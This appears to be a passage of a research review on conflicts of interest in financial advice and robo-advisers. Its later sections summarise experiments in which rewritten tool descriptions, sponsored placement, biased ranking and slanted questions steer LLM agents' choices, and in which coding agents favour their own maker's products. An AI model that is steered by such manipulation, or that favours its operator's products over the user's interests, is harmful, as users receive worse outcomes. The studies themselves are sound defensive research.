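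Bazley, Cici and Liao (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest among Affiliated Financial Advisors in 401(k) Plans*, studied plans with more than 100 participants from 2009 to 2019. They compared risk-adjusted returns before and after a plan added an adviser with those in plans that had none. Returns fell by about 0.22 percentage points a year, or about $134 on the average balance of $61,000, when the adviser belonged to the recordkeeper's group, but the researchers found no effect when the adviser was independent. The loss grew from 0.21 points in the first year to 0.33 in later years, as one would expect if workers took up the advice gradually.

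Several further tests point to steering. Without an adviser, workers put relatively less new money into the recordkeeper's funds than into others, and affiliated advisers offset that tendency. The fall in returns occurred only within the recordkeeper's funds, where it reached 0.34 points. The menus got no worse. The researchers found no improvement in participation, administrative fees or diversification that might make up for the loss. Workers did contribute about $125 more a year, but this was their own money.

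Employers choose their advisers, so plans that hired an affiliated one might have earned lower returns anyway. The researchers found no sign of this in the two years before the change. The size of the effect is less certain. The main tests cover only plans that offered target-date funds, which shift to lower-risk investments as retirement approaches. In the full sample, the loss was about 0.14 points. The data also don't record which workers spoke to an adviser. If many didn't, the loss to those who followed the advice was larger than the average.

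The study's findings on independent advisers are encouraging for designers of AI agents. These advisers had no stake in the conflicted company's funds and did not measurably pass the conflict on, even though the company had helped to shape the menus they worked with. But they could see the whole menu and make their own selection. An adviser who adopts a model portfolio receives a selection that someone else has already made, as does an agent that takes the top result from a comparison service, so independence may not protect clients in those cases.

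### Advisers who believe their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) questions whether self-interest explains bad advice at all. It examines the personal and client accounts of advisers at two large Canadian financial institutions. These advisers sold other companies' mutual funds. If they knew that the expensive funds were poor and sold them only for the commission, they should have avoided those funds in their own accounts.

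With their own money, the advisers traded often, chased past returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive active funds, just as they recommended to clients. After fees, both advisers and clients trailed the benchmark by about 3% a year. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, which suggests they weren't holding bad funds just to persuade clients to buy them. The researchers concluded that removing conflicts of interest may lower the cost of advice by less than policymakers hope.

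Commissions may still be partly to blame. The study can't establish where the advisers' beliefs came from, and an industry that earns its money from active funds may well recruit and train people who believe in them. Sincere belief also doesn't explain the bond sales Egan studied, since even a broker who likes reverse convertibles has no reason to prefer the worse of two otherwise identical ones. Belief probably explains some sales and commissions explain others.

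The Canadian result means that a well-meaning adviser can pass on someone else's bias. An adviser who trusts a provider's research might use it for a family member's account as readily as for a client's. Checking that adviser's pay or asking about their motives would not reveal the bias. Burke and colleagues similarly warned that penalties for bad advice may have little effect when the bias is unconscious.

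### Conflicted advice or no advice

Bad advice may still be better than what people would do alone. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that Canadian advisers led their clients to take more investment risk, which raised expected returns. But the advisers did little to tailor the portfolios, and their own holdings predicted their clients' holdings well. The advice cost clients an average of more than 2.7% a year, which offset all of the expected gain from the extra risk.

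In *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (2020), Chalmers and Reuter studied a retirement plan for Oregon's public universities that at first let new members use brokers paid by commission but later stopped. Less experienced investors were the most likely to choose a broker. After the plan dropped brokers, similar people turned to target-date funds. The brokers' clients had earned less than they would have in target-date funds of similar risk, partly because the brokers' fees averaged about 0.9% a year.

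Whether conflicted advice does harm depends on what the person would have done without it. As Bazley and colleagues summarise the Oregon study, brokers were more valuable when the plan had no low-cost, diversified default, and a good default removed most of the need for them. The same reasoning applies to a borrower whose agent consults a lender-funded comparison site. If the borrower would otherwise have gone to that site and clicked on the first loan, the agent passes on the site's conflict without making the borrower worse off, but it may do harm if the borrower would otherwise have asked a credit union.

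### What happens when people learn of the conflict

Many clients don't know enough about their adviser's pay to take it into account. In a 2011 survey of 7,800 American households that Burke and colleagues cite, a third of investors did not know how they paid for advice, and almost as many thought it was free. Psychologists have tested the obvious remedy, disclosure, in the laboratory.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, reports the best-known experiment. Students estimated the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a figure. The experimenters paid some advisers when the student's estimate was accurate and others when it was high. Some of the students whose advisers were paid for high estimates were told about this arrangement.

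| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the students more sceptical, and they marked the advice down by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the students' estimates still went up. Advisers earned more with disclosure, and the students they advised earned less. The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the students to discount their figures, and because they felt that a warning gave them licence to mislead. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, again found that disclosure could leave people worse off, and supported the idea of moral licence.

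Other experimenters have not always reproduced the harm. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found that advisers were equally untruthful with and without disclosure, and that the people they advised were equally mistrustful. They also found no sign that advisers considered deception more acceptable after a disclosure. The harm therefore seems to depend on the setting. Across the experiments, disclosure alone did little to protect the person receiving the advice, and Burke and colleagues likewise judged it unlikely to work in isolation.

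Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but felt more obliged to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private. Someone who learns from an AI agent that lenders pay a comparison site hears it from a third party and can decide in private, with no broker present to offend.

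Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the person they were advising. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. An operator deciding whether to take a share of a comparison site's fees from lenders can also refuse, which the site can't easily do if it depends on those fees.

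## Evidence from robo-advisers: enforcement cases, examinations and surveys

A robo-adviser chooses and manages investments by algorithm, with little or no human advice. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, concluded in March 2016 that digital tools "do not necessarily eliminate conflicts of interest" (quoted in *Turns Out Robots Don't Always Offer Conflict-Free Advice Either*, a news article from that week). Its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* drew on discussions with firms, software vendors and foreign regulators, and created no new rules. Early promoters of robo-advisers had said that algorithms removed the conflicts found in ordinary brokerage firms, since a program earns no commission. But commissions can still influence a human adviser who uses the tool, and a firm whose clients use it directly can still sell its own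 products or take a share of other companies' revenue.

FINRA was describing what could happen. Since then, the SEC has documented several cases in which it did.

### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A new client usually fills in an online questionnaire about goals, time horizon, income, other assets and tolerance for risk, according to an SEC bulletin for investors. The program typically uses the answers to place the client in a risk category, which has a preset mix of assets. At Wahed Invest, a robo-adviser for Muslim investors, the mix consisted of shares, gold, Islamic bonds and cash. The program then buys a fund or set of securities for each part of the mix, and later trades to restore the proportions when prices move.

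The client's answers determine the category, but the robo-adviser's owner decides how much of each category's portfolio is cash, which funds to use and where to send the trades. A single setting affects every client in the category, whereas a broker has to steer customers one at a time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare robo-advisers with ad blockers, recommender systems and spam filters as forerunners of AI agents. They treat default settings, fee structures and optimisation targets as choices about whose interests an agent will serve.

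Several kinds of income can influence these settings. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) lists management fees on the owner's own funds, revenue shared by affiliated companies, and income from lending securities or routing orders. Under payment for order flow, a trading firm pays a broker for sending it customers' orders. This gives the broker a reason to encourage trading, whichever investments the customer holds. Cash can also be profitable if the owner's group includes a bank.

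A cheap or free robo-adviser can also bring in customers for more expensive services. The SEC has pursued broadly similar conflicts outside robo-advice. In one settlement, an adviser and a broker-dealer paid about $5.2 million over conflicts in their dealings with retirement plan members, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2025).

### Cash at an affiliated bank

Charles Schwab, a US brokerage group that owns a bank, charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. Each portfolio held a preset share of its assets in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid to clients.

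From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's disclosures attributed the amount of cash in clients' portfolios to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said that Schwab had based the amount on how much money it wanted to make.

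Schwab's brochures did disclose that the bank earned income from the cash, according to the law firm Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of "No-Fee" Robo-Advisors*. A careful reader could therefore have learned of the conflict, but would also have read that a neutral method had set the allocation.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed in June 2022 to pay $187 million to harmed clients. About $52 million of this was disgorgement (the surrender of gains from a violation) and interest, and $135 million was a penalty. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. In a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, the company said it had designed the product to give competitive returns in different markets and to help clients through volatile periods. Holding cash can help in volatile periods, but Schwab's statement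 doesn't address the SEC's finding about returns at the same level of risk. Six days before the settlement, a federal judge had dismissed a class action by clients over the same product (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

The SEC brought a similar case against Ally Invest, part of the Ally Financial banking group, in March 2026. Ally's "Cash-Enhanced" account charged no advisory fee and kept 30% of each client's money in cash. For three years from September 2019, Ally recommended it by default to clients opening a robo-adviser account.

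Ally received its payments less directly than Schwab did. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), an outside clearing broker held the clients' cash and deposited it at several banks, including Ally's own. The banks paid interest to the clearing broker, which passed part of it to Ally's brokerage arm as a rebate. Ally's bank also earned money by lending the deposits it received. Anyone who checked only whether an affiliate held the clients' cash would have found an independent company and missed the rebate.

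In a hypothetical example, a client has $10,000 in such an account, so $3,000 is in cash. If Ally's companies together earn two percentage points on that cash, they make $60 a year, as much as they would from a 0.6% advisory fee. If the client could have earned four points more by investing the cash, the account costs the client $120 a year in lost returns. Investing it would also have meant more risk, so the $120 is not all waste, but a hidden charge can cost a client more than it earns the firm.

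Ally advertised the cash as a buffer against risk. The SEC accepted that Ally had weighed several factors, but found that it chose to hold 30% in cash partly to make up for not charging an advisory fee, and that it did not disclose this reason until August 2025. Ally also told clients that it managed their portfolios using Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method for balancing risk and return, but it applied the method only to the 70% that was not in cash.

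An AI agent that asked this service for a portfolio could have received the 30% allocation and the explanation about risk. Because cash does reduce risk, the agent would have had little reason to object. To find the problem, it would have needed to know why Ally chose 30% rather than, say, 10%.

Without admitting or denying the findings, Ally paid a $500,000 penalty to the US Treasury and had to send affected clients a copy of the order. The order did not require Ally to pay clients.

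### Clients' money in the owner's new fund

Wahed Invest managed portfolios that followed Islamic law, for an annual fee of 0.79% on accounts below $100,000 and 0.49% on larger ones. Until July 2019, it invested the stock portion of each account in shares of individual companies. That month it launched its own ETF, sold those shares and used more than $13 million of its clients' money as the fund's initial capital.

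Wahed gained in two ways from moving clients' money into its own new fund, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022). It would collect additional fees from some of those accounts, and the clients' money made the fund more attractive to other investors. Wahed did not tell clients any of this beforehand. It revised its official disclosure document on 31 July, after the money had moved, and sent clients two emails in August that did not mention the conflicts. It also had no adequate written procedure for deciding whether its own fund belonged in clients' portfolios.

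The order also covers other misconduct. For most of the preceding year, Wahed had advertised two funds of its own that did not exist and had promised periodic rebalancing that it never carried out. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $300,000 and agreed to hire an independent compliance consultant, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Robo-Adviser Sanctioned for Compliance Failures, Non-Adherence to Investment Process* (2022). The penalty covered all of this conduct, so the part due to the conflict is unknown. The violation in the conflict itself was that clients had no chance to refuse the new fund. The SEC did not find that the fund was a worse investment than the shares it replaced.

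A legal commentary on JD Supra describes an August 2021 case in which a robo-adviser replaced outside funds with its parent company's own. The robo-adviser had been using other companies' ETFs. When its parent, best known for refinancing student loans, began sponsoring two ETFs, the robo-adviser's investment committee approved them as replacements for two of the outside funds without considering any other outside funds. The robo-adviser then sold the old ETFs in 20,000 client accounts and bought the new ones on their second day of trading.

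The new ETFs charged nothing because the parent had waived the fee. The SEC still found a conflict, because the parent could end the waiver later, the clients' money made the new funds easier to trade, and a no-fee ETF was good advertising for the brand. An audit that looked only for payments would have missed this conflict. Moving clients from outside funds into the owner's new ones is also what Neiron, the VanEck executive, complained about in Australia.

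The robo-adviser told clients that their portfolios "may" include its parent's funds after its committee had already decided to include them. The sales also left about three-quarters of the clients owing capital gains tax, more than $1.4 million in total. The company later reimbursed these costs voluntarily and paid a $300,000 penalty.

These four cases show how an owner's interest can enter a robo-adviser, and they contain evidence that outside researchers rarely get, such as Schwab's internal analyses. They don't show how common the practice is. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (Ji, 2017), a Columbia Law Review article, explains that the SEC has limited resources and generally pursues only egregious violations. Smaller cases usually end in settlements, so no court tests the findings. The law firm Stradley Ronon adds that settled orders on conflicts tend to give only brief and mostly conclusory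 findings.

### What examiners found

Examinations cover more firms than enforcement cases do, including firms that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. In November 2021 the SEC's examinations staff published findings from a series of visits to advisers that provide automated advice or supply the platforms for it. Nearly all of them received a deficiency letter, which lists the problems examiners found, according to the law firm Dechert's summary, *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021).

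Many of the advisers gave clients inaccurate or incomplete information about conflicts, fees, trading practices or ownership, or none at all. Some did not disclose ties to, or payments from, companies that recommended them or executed their clients' trades. More than half had contracts that limited their liability in ways that might be inconsistent with their fiduciary duty.

The staff also found that many advisers did not test whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives. Some relied on questionnaires that collected only a few data points, and some had no procedures for checking that their algorithms worked as intended.

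Advisers that used a "white-label" platform, which another company builds and the adviser offers under its own name, had no policies for assessing the platform provider's practices, such as whether the algorithms worked as intended and whether rebalancing happened as disclosed. They generally could not change the platform's code, although many said the provider told them about changes. This is the most relevant finding for inherited conflicts because an AI agent's operator is in a similar position when it connects a fund recommender that it can neither inspect nor alter.

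The most common findings in these letters concerned compliance programmes, portfolio management and marketing, and a firm could receive a letter for a missing privacy notice. The letters therefore do not show that nearly all robo-advisers steer their clients. The staff chose a varied group of firms, not a random sample, and reported most results as "many" or "some". They did not report that any white-label platform favoured particular products, but the visits show that few firms would have been well prepared to notice if one did.

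Dechert thought some of the SEC staff's expectations were unrealistic because they required compliance officers, investment managers and software developers to work together more closely than was yet practical. But some firms already tested their algorithms at least quarterly, often with employees from several departments. Advisers with effective compliance programmes also had fewer problems in other areas. Manatt reports that automated services were again among the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026.

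### Surveys that found no hidden payments

Better Finance, a European group that represents individual investors, viewed the industry more favourably. For *Robo-Advice 5.0* (2020), its researchers posed as customers and read the websites and legal documents of 17 platforms in Europe, the United States, Australia and Singapore. Over five annual editions, they found no public evidence that any robo-adviser received money or other benefits for recommending a particular product. Most of the platforms said their advice was independent. The platforms were also much cheaper than banks and traditional advisers, mainly because most used only low-cost index ETFs.

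This is reasonable evidence that many robo-advisers avoid the commissions common in traditional advice, but weaker evidence that they have no conflicts, because the survey relied on what the platforms disclosed. Ally, for example, offered its account throughout 2020 but had not yet disclosed why the account held 30% in cash. The survey also concentrated on start-ups, which are less likely than Schwab or Ally to own a bank. It had to leave out some platforms because they now required sensitive personal data, such as bank details, before giving advice.

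Some platforms lacked even basic disclosures. Two of the 12 platforms checked on this point did not adequately disclose whether their advice was independent, and four more did not properly explain what independence meant. The researchers often had to search legal documents for this information.

The platforms in the survey recommended putting anywhere from 9% to 95% of the same customer's money in shares. Their forecasts of annual returns for an invented "Millennial" customer ranged from 1.8% to 12.8%. Different questionnaires and honest differences in method may explain some of this variation. But when recommendations vary so much, comparing platforms won't reveal steering unless it is extreme. For example, a portfolio with 30% in cash would not look unusual among these.

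### What automated advice can improve

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, measured what happened when clients of a brokerage in India used its free automated tool. The tool calculated a better balance for their existing shares and could add shares from a list of up to 15 that the brokerage had chosen. Clients could then make all the recommended trades with one click.

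Clients who had owned only a few different shares benefited most. They diversified, their portfolios became much less volatile and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients who already held more than ten shares traded more and paid more in trading fees, but on average their returns did not improve. Both groups became less prone to common mistakes such as chasing rising prices or selling shares that had gained value while keeping those that had lost it.

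People who choose to use such a tool may differ from those who don't, or may start using it just when they were about to change their habits anyway. To address this, the researchers looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the program. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up, and the results held.

The researchers did not look for steering and saw no ulterior motive in the brokerage's promotion of the tool. But the extra trading fees show how a tool can benefit clients on average and still create a conflict of interest. The tool helps beginners considerably, but a brokerage that charges fees for trades also gains when experienced clients trade more, even if those clients get nothing for it. The brokerage also chose the list of extra shares, so a less scrupulous company could have sold places on it.

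As with the Oregon retirement plan, the harm from a conflict depends on what advice the investor would otherwise get. Someone who holds three shares may be better off with a slightly biased robo-adviser than with no advice, though not as well off as with an unbiased one.

### Loyalty or care

In US law, an investment adviser's fiduciary duty consists of a duty of care, to give advice that suits the client, and a duty of loyalty, not to put the adviser's own interests first. When Ji wrote, critics in the industry and the press argued that robo-advisers could never meet the duty of care, because a short questionnaire cannot replace a conversation with a human adviser. Ji replied that these critics held robo-advisers to a higher standard than the law sets for traditional advisers, and that nothing in a robo-adviser's structure prevents it from meeting the legal standard.

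Ji considered loyalty the more serious problem because a firm can program its existing conflicts into an algorithm. Ji therefore urged the SEC to focus less on judging the quality of automated advice and more on conflicts, and proposed a two-part rule requiring robo-advisers to disclose their conflicts more transparently.

Much of the later record supports Ji. The Schwab and Ally cases, and the central charges about new funds in the other two, concerned loyalty. In each, the firm had its own reason for choosing a setting that clients could easily have mistaken for neutral. Regulators may also find failures of loyalty easier to prove. It is hard to say how much cash a portfolio should hold, but an internal document showing that the company chose the amount to replace lost fees is fairly clear evidence of disloyalty.

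The case for neglecting care is weaker. The examiners found untested algorithms and thin questionnaires at many firms, and recommendations that put 9% or 95% of the same customer's money in shares can't all be suitable. A failure of care also caused the tax bills from the sale of the outside ETFs. Checking the quality of advice can also expose disloyalty, since Schwab's own analyses of returns were an important part of the case against it.

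Disclosure is a limited remedy too. In the experiments with human advisers, it did little on its own to protect the people receiving advice. Schwab's clients could read that the bank earned money from their cash, but not how much holding that cash was likely to cost them.

Ji's proposal also fits a robo-adviser with its own conflict better than one that inherits a conflict. An adviser that rents a biased white-label platform may earn nothing from the bias and so have no conflict of its own to disclose. If that adviser is at fault, it is for failing to check the platform, which is a failure of care.

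## Experiments on which tool or product an agent picks

An agent with access to several loan-comparison services has to choose one before it sees any loans. If it tends to choose services that lenders pay, those services' conflicts of interest will affect its user more often, however carefully it reads the results. Researchers have studied these choices by giving language models several tools that do the same job, or several products on a mock shopping page, and changing one detail at a time.

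### Choosing among equivalent tools

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from real online services for tasks such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. It has ten groups of five interchangeable tools and, for each group, 100 requests that any of the five could answer. An unbiased model would pick each tool a fifth of the time. The researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

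Their bias score is half the sum of the gaps between each tool's share of the calls and its fair share of 20%. If one tool gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, the gaps add up to 80 points, so the score is 0.4. This means 40% of the calls would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal. The researchers calculate one score for the tools and another for positions in the list, then average the two.

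Across seven models, the average of the tool and position scores ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. These scores are high, since a model that always picked the same tool would average only 0.4, with 0.8 for tools and zero for positions. A model that always picked the first tool listed would also average 0.4. Shuffling the list removes the effect of position but not a preference for particular tools. Most of the models also preferred the same tools, so asking a second model to check the choice would often produce the same answer.

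The best predictor of a tool's share of selections was how closely its description matched the request, but the seven features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in a group, the tools sometimes traded places and sometimes kept nearly the same shares. Changing the tools' names had smaller and less consistent effects.

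Training can also create a preference. The researchers further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of text full of references to one language-identification tool. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, which is still below a fair share. Most of the increase came in the first third of the training. A company that published a lot about its service might similarly lead future models to choose that service more often, although its text would be a far smaller part of their training data.

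### How far wording alone moves the choice

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. The researchers then edited one description and tested each pair in both orders. With the most effective edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original.

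Editing the description did not change what the tool could do, and single edits hardly affected how many requests GPT-4.1 answered correctly, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed them. Across ten models, tools with the strongest kind of single edit had a correct-use rate of 82%, against 7% for the originals. When two tools with heavily edited descriptions competed, the models used them about equally. Equal commissions cancel out in a similar way in Inderst and Ottaviani's theory, but here a provider that describes its tool plainly loses most of its calls.

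In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) automated the rewriting of tool names and descriptions. Each model initially picked the target tool about 20% of the time when choosing among five suitable tools.

| Model | Share of calls after rewriting |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% |

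These are the best results from several attempts per tool, so a typical rewrite would achieve less. But a cruder method, which added the same text to every description, did better than the automated one on five of the six models, so a provider would need little expertise. The researchers also found that two defences, paraphrasing the descriptions and filtering out unnatural text, made the models' choices more even.

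None of these tools was a paid adviser, but the results suggest how much a paid adviser could gain. Suppose that one of five services in the loan example's four-step chain is paid, and that the three steps after the agent's choice keep their probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If the agent picks the paid service 20% of the time, steering costs the user about 0.45 per request. If the agent picks it 82% of the time, which was DeepSeek's rate, the cost rises to about 1.8, even though the service's ranking is equally biased in both cases.

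A description that gets a tool chosen once may also affect later calls. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* introduces TBMT, a benchmark for conversations with several requests. Models tended to reuse a tool they had already chosen, even after other exchanges with the user, and sometimes when it was the wrong tool for the new request. A loan service chosen for the first call in a conversation might therefore also get later questions about insurance or savings. The researchers reduced the effect by altering a small fraction of the model's neurons, which an operator can do only with access to the model's internals.

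### Choosing at random among suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. A small model lists the tools that can handle the request, and the program picks one at random. This method reduced the average bias score for GPT-4.1 mini from 0.380 to 0.094.

The filter wrongly excludes some suitable tools and adds a model call to every request. The researchers tested it on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, two to five of them suitable. It almost never let an unsuitable tool through, but it excluded about 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two were suitable.

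Random choice doesn't take into account who funds each service. It stops a service with a conflict of interest from winning extra calls through the wording of its description, but gives that service the same chance as any other. If lenders fund four of the five suitable loan services, the agent will call a lender-funded service 80% of the time. A company could also register several near-identical services to improve its odds. An operator that cared about funding would need to know who funds each service and include that in the filter.

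### When an agent picks its own maker's product

*The Quiet Bundling*, from the newsletter Free Systems, tested whether coding agents favour the companies that made them. It covers about 3,600 decisions by Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. Some tasks asked for a program that calls an AI model but didn't specify which company's. Claude Code chose Anthropic's software development kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When asked to choose a model to act as judge in an evaluation, both agents nearly always chose one from their own company. But neither gave higher marks to code labelled as its own company's work.

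The researchers then told each agent that the rival's kit was better, citing invented performance figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's kit 88% of the time. The software around the model seems to be the reason. Claude Code gives the model a list of skills that includes one for Anthropic's own kit, and the model cited this skill in its reasoning. Without that software, the same model chose Anthropic's kit 22% of the time when free to choose, and 16% of the time after reading the claims about OpenAI's.

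This conflict belongs to the operator, so it isn't an inherited one. Some of the preference may be harmless, since a developer who uses Claude Code probably already has an Anthropic account. But the skill description influenced the model in much the same way as a called service's tool description can, by being in the text the model reads. The test also shows that resistance to persuasion is hard to interpret. Claude Code was right not to act on the false figures, but it seems to have resisted because of its default, and it might have ignored true figures too.

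### Choosing between a human expert and an algorithm

An agent may also have to choose between a human adviser and an automated one. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, first tested eight models in mid-2024. Asked to rate their trust on a scale of 1 to 100, the models rated human experts between 5 and 31 points higher than algorithms, on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from a human, ten from an algorithm, and the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, but when the task was to predict whether offenders would reoffend, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time.

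In January 2026 the researchers repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models were much better at betting on the more accurate predictor and showed only a weak preference for the algorithm. In the trust ratings, they now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse.

Newer models can therefore use a track record when they have one. But an agent choosing between a broker and a robo-adviser will rarely have ten past recommendations from each with known outcomes. Without that record, the trust ratings are probably the better guide to which one the agent will choose, and those ratings have changed direction in less than two years.

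### Position and labels on products

Once an agent has called a service, it has to choose among the products the service returns. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and whether it had a label such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".

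All three models favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was five times as likely to pick a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a ranked list of product data, which is close to what a tool returns. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

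The table shows how often a model picks a product that it would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The first two columns give the researchers' figures, and the last combines their estimates for the "Sponsored" label and for a move from the bottom row to the top.

| Model | Labelled "Sponsored" | Labelled "Overall Pick" | "Sponsored" and moved to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 25% |
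| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 11% |

A "Sponsored" label thus slightly reduces a product's chances of being picked, but the position that comes with it can more than offset the loss. The label's wording matters even more. The experiment assigned the "Overall Pick" label at random, so it carried no information about quality, yet it at least doubled a product's chances. The CFPB has described paid "featured" marks. If models treat these marks as endorsements, sellers gain from both the position and the label.

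Product descriptions affected agents' choices less than tool descriptions did. When a seller's AI rewrote one product's description without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect. Models can also compare products by price and rating, whereas a tool usually comes with only its name, description and list of inputs. But models don't always use prices and ratings well. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that adding misleading cues to worse options could make even highly capable models pass over the best one.

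### Newer models in marketplaces that steer

In Allouah and colleagues' main experiment, no product was objectively the right choice, but in *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), each shopping request had exactly one best product. Agents shopped on nine mock marketplaces, each with a neutral version and a version that favoured other products through methods such as sponsored placement, biased ranking and late disclosure of costs. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the other.

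Sponsored placement was the most powerful single method, cutting the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, from 100% to 63%. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The slot therefore did more than draw attention to the product, because agents had usually looked at it before the move without buying it.

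With all the methods active, more reasoning raised the share of attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product from 52% at the low setting to 90% at the high one. But in a catalogue of more than 2,000 products, the model at its high setting bought the best product in none of 50 attempts, stopping each time on the first of 88 pages of results. In the neutral version of the same catalogue, it bought the best product 90% of the time.

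Li and colleagues then had the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and check its decision before buying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large catalogue from zero to 80%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, had a success rate of only 4% on the ordinary tasks with the same procedure. The procedure also can't help when a service has left the best product out of its catalogue.

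### Whom the agent works for, and what it asks

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, found that an agent penalizes sponsored labels less when its instructions say it works for the booking platform. In a purely inherited conflict, the agent works for the user, so the penalty should be larger. An assistant that a travel site supplies to its own customers may protect them less than one that works for the user, even if both run on the same model.

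A sponsor can also influence a recommendation through the questions an assistant asks, even when there is no sponsored content to label. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) split a shopping assistant into two parts. The first part asked a simulated shopper which of two features mattered more. The second part, which had no information about sponsorship, read the answer and recommended one of two products. It chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions, and in 70% when Li instructed the first part to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. The shopper was worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none.

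The recommending model properly used the information it had. A second model made the same choices from the same answers, and a simple statistical rule showed a similar effect. The test was small and used invented products and preferences. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's financial interest but asked the assistant to stay helpful, changed no choices. The result still matters for agents that call robo-advisers or loan sites, because these services also decide which questions to ask. If the questions are slanted, an agent could answer them truthfully and still get a slanted recommendation.

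### The incentive to leave the label off

If an agent picks a product less often when it is labelled as advertising than when it appears in the same position without the label, the seller has a reason to prefer an unlabelled position. The service that sells the position then has a reason to omit the label or use one that sounds like praise. The same incentive appears in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, where a hidden kickback is worth more to a firm than a disclosed one. An agent's tendency to avoid labelled advertising therefore protects users only if someone requires services to label it.

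Operators can weaken the incentive by making a product's position in the list matter less. Since telling a model to ignore position doesn't work well, the agent's program could shuffle the returned products before the model reads them, with any labels still attached. Shuffling would also discard any useful information in an honest ranking. For loans, the program could instead sort by total cost, which doesn't depend on the service's ranking, but this works only if the service reports every fee.

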